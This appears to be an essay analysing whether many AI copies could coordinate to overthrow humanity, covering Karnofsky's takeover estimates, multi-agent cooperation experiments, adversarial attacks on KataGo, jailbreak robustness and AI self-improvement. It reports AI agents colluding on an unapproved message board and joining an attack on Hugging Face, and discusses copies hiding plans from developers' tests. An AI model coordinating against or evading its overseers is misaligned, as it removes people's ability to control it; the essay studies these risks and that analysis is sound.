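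Greater intelligence would help most with communication. A group of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred, so keeping everyone informed soon takes a lot of work. AI systems already read and write much faster than people, and more intelligent ones would misunderstand one another less. Intelligence also helps indirectly with the other problems, because clever people can write contracts that punish cheating or find a trade nobody else had noticed. This may partly explain why students at more selective American universities cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

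In theory, perfect rationality can make cooperation harder. If both players know how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma will last, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last one. Since both will cheat in that round whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Two perfectly rational players who each know that the other is rational therefore cheat in every round, while real people often cooperate until near the end.

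### What copies could do

AI systems might avoid some of these problems because developers can copy them. Once a company has trained a system, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows, all with the same weights (the numbers that determine how the system behaves). A firm may need years to train a thousand good engineers, but it could make a thousand copies of an AI engineer in an afternoon, and each copy would know everything the original had learned.

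Copies might also share goals, which would remove conflicts of interest and the temptation to free ride if they all wanted the same outcome, such as eliminating a particular disease. But even identical copies would be rivals if each wanted as much computing power as possible for itself.

A group planning a revolt must also overcome each member's fear of rebelling alone. People who hate their government may stay quiet for years because each is unsure whether the others would join in. A copy of an AI system could instead reason that the other copies, having the same weights, will probably make the same decision when they see the same evidence.

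Programs can sometimes verify one another's commitments in a way that people can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A program can follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat". If both players submit this program, they both cooperate, even if they play only once, and neither could do better by switching to a different program.

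Today's AI systems can't do this reliably. Nobody can yet predict from a system's billions of weights how it will behave in every situation. A system would also need proof that the weights it had inspected were the ones running, and that the other system had received no secret instructions. A superintelligence might solve these problems. Two systems with different goals could then agree to build a successor that pursued a compromise between those goals, provided they could control what they built.

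### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems with only human-level ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a system that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. To estimate how many copies its developer could run, he uses figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which predicts how much computing power future AI will need, partly from comparisons with the brain.

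Karnofsky assumes that training the system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

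He was imagining a system built around 2036. Public estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10^26 operations, about 1/2,000 of what he assumed. At 10^14 operations a second for each copy, that much computing could run about 160,000 copies for a year, or nearly two million for a month.

An estimate based on hardware is similar. A recent AI processor can do very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, enough to run ten copies, so a data centre with 500,000 processors could run about five million at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also expects millions of copies, based on the size of the clusters projected for about 2027. He thinks they could work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, although waiting for things to happen in the outside world might slow them down. At those speeds, a million copies that never had to wait would do as much thinking as 10 million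 to 100 million people.

These numbers are uncertain because nobody knows how much computing power a human-level system would need. If each copy needed ten times as much as Karnofsky assumed, there would be a tenth as many copies. Most copies would also be working for customers, who would notice if they stopped. Still, a few million skilled copies working around the clock would be a formidable opponent if they acted together.

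Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, for some strange reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He doesn't try to show that AI systems would coordinate better than people do, and notes only that they would have plenty of ways to contact one another, such as email. Some critics expect a balance of power if many companies and governments have AI. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AI systems preferred to cooperate with one another against people, because the outcome would depend on the total strength of each side. This is correct if there are only two sides, but the critics doubt that all the AI systems would be on the same side.

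### Why copies may not act together

Copies of the same AI system do different jobs for different people. One might work for a bank and another for the regulator that inspects it, each with its own instructions and its own record of past work. If the system gets its goals mainly from its instructions, its copies would oppose one another as readily as lawyers who went to the same law school. They would be more likely to unite if their goals came mainly from training. Nobody knows whether instructions or training would matter more in a superintelligence.

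Copies with the same weights also share mistakes. If three reviewers each miss one error in ten, only one error in a thousand gets past all three when their misses are independent, but one in ten does when they are copies that miss the same errors. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on shared models could turn isolated failures into correlated ones. They are concerned about human institutions, but a group of copies planning a takeover would have the same weakness, and a trick that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest.

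The developers have the copies' weights too, so they can put a copy in thousands of invented situations and see whether it ever joins a revolt. If they do this often, a copy that receives a real invitation to revolt can't easily tell it from a test.

A secret becomes harder to keep as the number of conspirators grows. If a million copies know about a plan and each has an independent one in 100,000 chance of revealing it, the chance that they all stay quiet is less than one in 20,000 (0.99999^1,000,000). Copies wouldn't behave independently, which improves the odds of secrecy. Most of them also wouldn't need to know the plan, but the fewer copies take part, the less their total number matters.

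The difficulty of communicating would limit even a perfectly loyal group. Karnofsky's 317 million copies would form about 5 × 10^16 pairs, far too many for every copy to talk to every other. They would need a hierarchy, as people do. If each copy managed ten others, there would be about nine levels. If 5 per cent of the important information got lost at every level, only 63 per cent would reach the bottom (0.95^9). AI systems might lose much less, but they would still need time to keep so many copies up to date.

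Systems from rival developers also have different weights, and probably different goals. Each would have to decide whether it would be better off in a world run by the other systems or in one where people still had some power. People could offer it a deal too, since they already own the data centres, but they might find it as hard to make a believable promise as the AI systems would.

### The comparison with corporations

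Large corporations already seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet, as Grace points out, they have not taken over. Besides restraint by their human employees, the possible reasons she mentions are that corporations are not coherent enough or not intelligent enough.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying the result from someone else. The cost of organising work internally rises with size, because managers lose track of what is happening and employees pursue their own interests, and this limits how large the firm can get. If copies of an AI were cheaper to manage than people, an AI-run firm could grow much larger before reaching that limit.

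Corporations are also not much better than their best members at the hardest kinds of thinking. As in Grace's example of mathematics, hiring more people of the same ability mostly means that more problems get solved, not harder ones. People can sometimes solve somewhat harder problems by combining partial ideas.

A 1999 chess game shows both the benefit and the limit of combining many people's judgment. Garry Kasparov played against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, with advice from four strong young players. The World played far better than its average voter could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he won after four months.

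A company of superintelligent copies would not have this limit, because each member would already think better than the best human. The comparison with corporations is good evidence that size and ambition alone don't lead to takeover, but weaker evidence about systems that think better than any person and are easier to coordinate. Researchers have begun to measure how easy AI systems are to coordinate.

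### Experiments with teams of AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team had about the same computing budget as a single agent. On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse, but the results varied widely from task to task.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
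|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The best teams raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35 to 63 per cent because the work divides naturally. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news. But making a wall in Minecraft, a video game about building, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams wasted effort by having one agent look up the recipe and another check supplies that everyone could already see. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents rarely helps when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time.

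*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, in which teams help with work that splits into separate parts and do worse when the parts depend on each other. A million copies could search for software errors very efficiently, since each can examine different code, but they would gain much less on a plan whose steps must be done in order. The equal budgets also matter, because a group with spare computing power could tolerate some waste.

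AI agents often fail as a team at things they can do alone. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same program. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. When the agents could exchange messages, their changes clashed directly less often, but the pairs were no more successful. The agents sent vague or late messages, misjudged what their partners were doing and sometimes broke explicit promises.

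These problems may shrink as models improve. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took puzzles that a model could usually solve alone and split the information between two copies of it. The success rates of the weakest of the 11 models fell by about half, and more capable models lost less. Many pairs failed because a copy invented facts, didn't ask for what it was missing or accepted its partner's answer without checking. Telling the copies to avoid these mistakes recovered about 38 per cent of the loss. However, the puzzles were artificial. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, also describes an earlier analysis of seven multi-agent frameworks in which simple changes to instructions were not enough.

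Willingness to help seems to be separate from skill. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of the same model share information to complete tasks, and told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. Copies lost nothing by sharing. Perfect cooperation would have completed about 204 tasks. Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 and copies of OpenAI's o3-mini 103, but copies of the more capable o3 completed only 34.

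To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. When a program answered every request for information, the o3 copies reached 95 per cent of the perfect score. When a program made the requests and the copies had to answer them, they reached only 15 per cent. The copies could do the work but didn't give one another the information they needed. General ability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, although eight is too few to rule out a relationship.

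This is direct evidence that copies of a model can fail to cooperate even when they have identical weights and instructions. But a small reward for sharing greatly improved the models that withheld information. Developers have strong commercial reasons to train their agents to work together, so the weakness may not last.

Teams of different models can also fail to make full use of their best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had groups of four discuss difficult questions and then vote. The groups scored between 6 and 41 per cent below their best member, even when told which member was the expert, because they tended to compromise between good and bad answers. Larger groups did worse. Human teams, by contrast, usually defer to a known expert. The tendency to compromise also made the AI teams hard to sabotage, since a member that argued for wrong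 answers had little influence. People might therefore struggle to disrupt an alliance of AI systems by planting a disloyal member in it.

AI agents have also cooperated when nobody wanted them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some gave up their own tasks to help the rest, according to Greenblatt's summary with the same title (2026). Agents facing the same obstacle can therefore cooperate in large numbers without anyone planning it.

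### How quickly people coordinate

People would also have to coordinate to resist a takeover, and their record against recognised threats is mixed. They did well in protecting the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited production of the gases. Every UN member eventually joined, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent.

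Governments have done much worse with climate change. In 1992 they agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but by 2024 annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990. Scientists had identified the cause and the remedy in both cases, so a lack of intelligence was not the main reason for the difference.

Free riding was much easier to prevent with CFCs than with carbon emissions. A small number of companies made most CFCs, substitutes soon became available, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and a country that cut its emissions paid the full cost while sharing the benefit with everyone else.

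Like CFCs, the most capable AI systems currently come from a few companies, which run them in a limited number of large data centres. But a country that switched off its AI systems when others did not might fall behind its rivals, and the shutdown would do more harm as hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on them. Governments might agree faster if the threat was obvious and immediate, as it is in a war. Even so, the ozone treaty came more than two years after the discovery of the hole. If a takeover lasted only weeks, governments would have to rely mostly on agreements and shutdown procedures they had already prepared.

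## Would a superintelligence overcome its own flaws faster than people overcome theirs?

How easily a superintelligence would win a conflict with people depends partly on which side fixes its weaknesses sooner. Better training may teach AI agents to work together well. Even a superintelligence may do a few cognitive tasks badly, and one serious blunder in a conflict can outweigh many brilliant decisions, but this weakness may shrink too. People can prepare treaties and shutdown procedures before a crisis, and they can use their own AI systems to make up for slow or biased thinking.

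### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. An ordinary program predicts its opponent's replies by computing what it would play itself. The adversary instead used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to exploit patterns in KataGo's play rather than to play well.

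The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, which won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

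The ring attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than it needs to beat the best human players. The attack still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes a good home computer over an hour. Training the attacking program took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The program otherwise played so poorly that it lost to human amateurs.

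People could learn the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked, superhuman KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. This is the reverse of handicap chess, where a superhuman engine can often beat people despite starting with fewer pieces.

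KataGo's general skill had not removed the flaw, and years of use by professionals and enthusiasts had not revealed it. But the researchers who found it had very favourable conditions, because they could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed and see its network's output for any position. The developers of a superintelligence would have similar access while they controlled it. People who had already lost control of it would probably lack that access, and would have to find its flaws by watching what it did.

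### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the updated program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs. The first was this extra practice, which by then had continued for more than a year. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to resist an attacker, the attacker learned to beat the improved KataGo, and so on. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame for misjudging large groups. The team trained new attackers against each program.

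| Program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one almost from scratch. The exception was a new trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rules stopped it from taking one back.

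The repairs still made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 per cent when KataGo examined eight times as many positions. During the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely.

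Programs for smaller games have similar problems. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that two agents could be closely matched against each other in a card game, yet score 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though this result comes from a single run for each defence. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), programs that had learned simple poker and other games by playing themselves remained vulnerable to an attacker that removed some of their legal moves, even after more training. None of these programs was superhuman, and the attacker that removed moves had more power than an opponent who must follow the rules. But both results support the finding from Go that a system's strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to how it copes with an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

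### Whether general systems have fewer blind spots

KataGo can only play Go. Nobody could explain the ring attack to it, and it couldn't notice that it had lost ten games in the same way. A superintelligence could read about its mistakes, look for more of the same kind and change its plans. It could also train its own adversaries, as the researchers did. These abilities are the best reason to expect it to fix known flaws quickly.

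Some evidence of this comes from language models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that many attacks on the company's reasoning models succeeded less often when the models had longer to think, and in several cases the success rate fell almost to zero. The UK AI Security Institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. In late 2025 it reported that its experts had taken about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, though they had found one for every system they tested.

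Size alone seems to help less. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues (2024) found that larger language models did not consistently resist attacks better unless they had been specifically trained to. Larger models learned more from each example in this training, but training them took more computing. In all the models the team studied, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did, but the trend suggested that defenders of very large models might eventually have the advantage.

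Knowing about a mistake is also not enough to correct it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

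The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their judgement was much worse. They began with sensible ideas, many close to the original authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

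Automated reviewers pointed out to the agents many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, yet the agents responded mainly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also broke explicit rules about paper length. Another agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the projects and failed in much the same ways.

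This is a small study, and the markers knew that AI had written the papers. Two of its senior researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, had previously argued that AI is a normal technology, though they published the reviews so that others could judge the work. The study is good evidence that a system can be excellent at one part of a job and poor at another, but weak evidence that the gap will last, because newer models existed by the time the paper appeared. People also misjudge where such gaps are. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

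Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers might close this gap by using automated reviewers' verdicts to train AI systems to do better research, if the reviewers can reliably recognise bad work. Checkable answers helped AI systems improve quickly in mathematics in much the same way. Nobody knows yet whether the reviewers are reliable enough. They rejected two bad papers, but they might have rejected good ones too. A system would get less feedback on the judgement needed for a takeover, since it can't rehearse a takeover.

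### The AI system's own control problem

A system could also overcome its flaws by rebuilding itself or designing a better successor. It would then face the same danger people worry about when they build AI, since a more capable system with different goals might work against its builder.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) examined this danger with a model based on Bostrom's example of an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the model, people have different strengths, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. A person of strength *s* owns resources *f*(*s*), and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. If the AI system is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources, it takes everyone's resources.

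It may begin with no strength, however. If gaining strength *y* costs *c*(*y*), the system chooses *y* to make

∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

as large as possible. The integral is everything owned by people weaker than *y*. Suppose resources are equally divided and add up to 1, so that the integral is simply *y*. If strength costs 0.4*y*², an extra unit of strength always brings in 1 and never costs more than 0.8, so the system keeps going until it owns everything. If strength costs *y*², it stops at *y* = 0.5, because any more would cost more than it brought in. The system must also be able to pay as it goes, by using what it takes from the weakest people to overpower those who are a little stronger.

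Gans then assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires switching on one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip system has no power of its own, so this specialist would be stronger. It would take the paperclip system's resources and use them to gain still more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip system foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It can safely switch on a research specialist, which has no power to take its resources and has the same reason not to switch on a system that could. All these systems therefore have to get their resources by trading.

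He considers whether the paperclip system could solve the problem by programming the specialist to hand over what it takes, but thinks the specialist might keep gaining power anyway, in case it was needed again. He also admits that his conclusion fails if a system can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and says his paper can't settle whether that is possible. The model is also limited because its agents can't form alliances, and because a stronger specialist is certain to turn on its maker, so the maker never has to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

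In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without the assumption about specialists. He argues that even a system that retrains itself could end up with different goals. Training rewards a system for results, but the system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied those results. In one experiment, a program was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

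The same could happen to a successor. A system that had learned to value bending wire into paperclips might train a more efficient one that learned to value casting them from metal. The first system would see this as a failure, however many paperclips the new one made. It couldn't easily copy its own goals into the new one, because nobody knows how to find them among billions of numerical weights. It would run the same risk if it changed its own code instead. Salib says in a comment on a shorter version of the paper that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it wouldn't change itself back.

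Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising that improved AI could endanger them, and aligning it with their own goals.

| Order of abilities | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself without pausing |
| Recognise first | Waits until it can both improve and align |
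| Align first | Improves itself as soon as it can |

He expects recognition to come first, because most people can understand the danger but only a few can advance AI research. He expects alignment to come last, since there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. AI progress would then level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", and people would have a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment were easy enough to come earlier, he argues, people would probably have solved it too.

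But an AI system might find alignment easier than people do. It could have access to its own weights, run experiments on copies of itself and compare its successor's choices with its own. It would only have to pass on the goals it already had, while people disagree about which goals an AI system should have. A superintelligence would also be better at research than the human-level systems whose behaviour Salib is mainly predicting. He accepts that if people built superhuman AI themselves, it would probably solve alignment before people did.

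Alternatively, a system might accept the risk. Suppose it expects to achieve 20 per cent of its aims if it stays as it is, all of them with a loyal successor and none with a disloyal one. Building the successor is then worthwhile on average if the chance of loyalty is above 20 per cent. A system whose developers were about to replace it would have even less to lose. A system could also choose improvements such as faster hardware, which Salib regards as fairly low-risk for it but easier for people to notice.

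Today's AI systems help build others when people ask them to. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. GPT-4 could already explain the danger that Salib describes, so being able to explain it evidently doesn't stop AI systems from doing this work. But today's systems may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a system with such goals would act.

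The control problem is a reason to doubt that a system would improve itself without limit as soon as it could. It protects us much less from a system that is already superintelligent, which may be able to take over without improving itself further. The problem could still make such a system wary of delegating to powerful helpers it didn't fully trust.

### People with AI tools

People facing a superintelligence would have AI systems too, so Grace argues that it should be compared with people who have the best available AI tools. An AI agent that produced pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person using the image generators of 2022. She claims only that the gap between AI agents and people with tools might be small enough for other forces to keep people in control, not that people with tools would be better.

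Grace sees three advantages that agents might keep. Some abilities may not be available as tools. An agent can also fit every step of a job to its final goal, which a tool that does only one step cannot do. And an ability of one's own is easier to use than a tool, which is why someone good at mental arithmetic calculates more often than someone who has to find a calculator. She expects this convenience to matter most in short, fast tasks and least in large, important ones such as advanced science. People with tools would therefore be weakest in a conflict where circumstances changed by the minute.

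Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument about tools in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say that people get most of their power from technology rather than biology, and that better AI will add to that power. They doubt that AI can greatly outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at predicting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

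AI systems' later success against elite debaters is evidence that AI can outperform people at persuasion in general, but not yet at the kind of persuasion a takeover would require. Nobody has shown that AI has a large advantage over the best human forecasters.

Adding a person to an AI system doesn't always help. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI system alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI system at the task, and to do worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better.

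People can make a system's decisions less accurate by overruling good advice. Suppose an AI system is right in 95 per cent of cases and a person overrules it in a tenth of all cases. If the system would have been right in 80 per cent of the overruled cases and the person is right in 40 per cent, overall accuracy falls to 91 per cent. To improve on the system, the person has to recognise the cases it gets wrong, which becomes harder as its mistakes become rarer and less like human ones.

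Medical studies of doctors working with AI have found both problems and benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which included more than 100,000 women, divided the work more clearly. An AI system sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists. The radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual two readers and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read.

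Relying on tools may also weaken the skills people need when the tools fail. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the decline.

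People once added a lot to a good chess program's play, but they now add little. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, largely because the amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and when. If the same happened with political and military judgement, people would do best to accept their AI system's advice unchanged, and their safety would depend on whether the system was on their side.

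The attack on KataGo is more encouraging. People found a flaw they had never found by themselves, using an AI system that was worse at Go than KataGo but trained to look for its weaknesses. One of them then exploited the flaw without the system's help.

### How closely rivals follow the leader

The tools people use to resist an AI system will be more useful if they are almost as capable as that system. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed ahead of its rivals for about a year after its release in March 2023. In 2025, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI each led widely used public rankings for a time. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

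Epoch had also estimated, in October 2025, that open models were about three months behind the leading models on average. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. This would help people in a conflict with a superintelligence, because a system that gained control of one AI company could not withdraw copies that people already had elsewhere. But the system could also use open models itself, or take its time finding flaws in them.

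A delay of a few months is short now but could matter if progress accelerated. If the leader's AI systems made its research ten times as fast, seven months of its work would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. Its rivals would fall about that far behind unless their own research also accelerated. Public rankings may also understate the gap, because companies can use their best systems privately for months before releasing them.

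Karnofsky's objection to relying on a balance of power still applies, because rival systems protect people only if enough of them stay on the human side. A rival trained to copy the leader's outputs might share some of its flaws or goals. Salib's argument offers some hope that rivals would side with people, because a much more capable system with different goals would threaten weaker AI systems too. The weaker systems would have a reason to help people stop it, though perhaps also a reason to surrender early on good terms. The safest allies would be systems without goals of their own, if developers could make them capable enough and check that they really had none.

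### Reducing human bias

People can also correct some of their own flaws. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games that taught players to recognise common errors, such as looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe. One session reduced these errors by about a third or more, and two months later the reduction was still about a quarter or more. In a later study of 290 business students, those who had played one of the games before analysing a case were 29 per cent less likely to choose a bad solution that fitted their first impression.

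Institutions can do more, because they don't rely on each person to notice a bias. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register in advance which outcome they would measure, only two did. Other rules changed too, but registration made it much harder for researchers to search their results for a favourable outcome and present it as the one they had planned to study.

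These improvements spread slowly. Each new generation has to learn them again, and governments under pressure may abandon procedures that would have prevented a mistake. When developers correct a fault in an AI model, they can update every copy they control within hours, so a superintelligence would probably correct the flaws it knew about much faster than people correct theirs. KataGo's blind spot lasted for years because nobody knew about it, and it remained after more than a year of work to fix it. The flaws in a superintelligence that would be most useful to people are ones like this, which they could find before it did.
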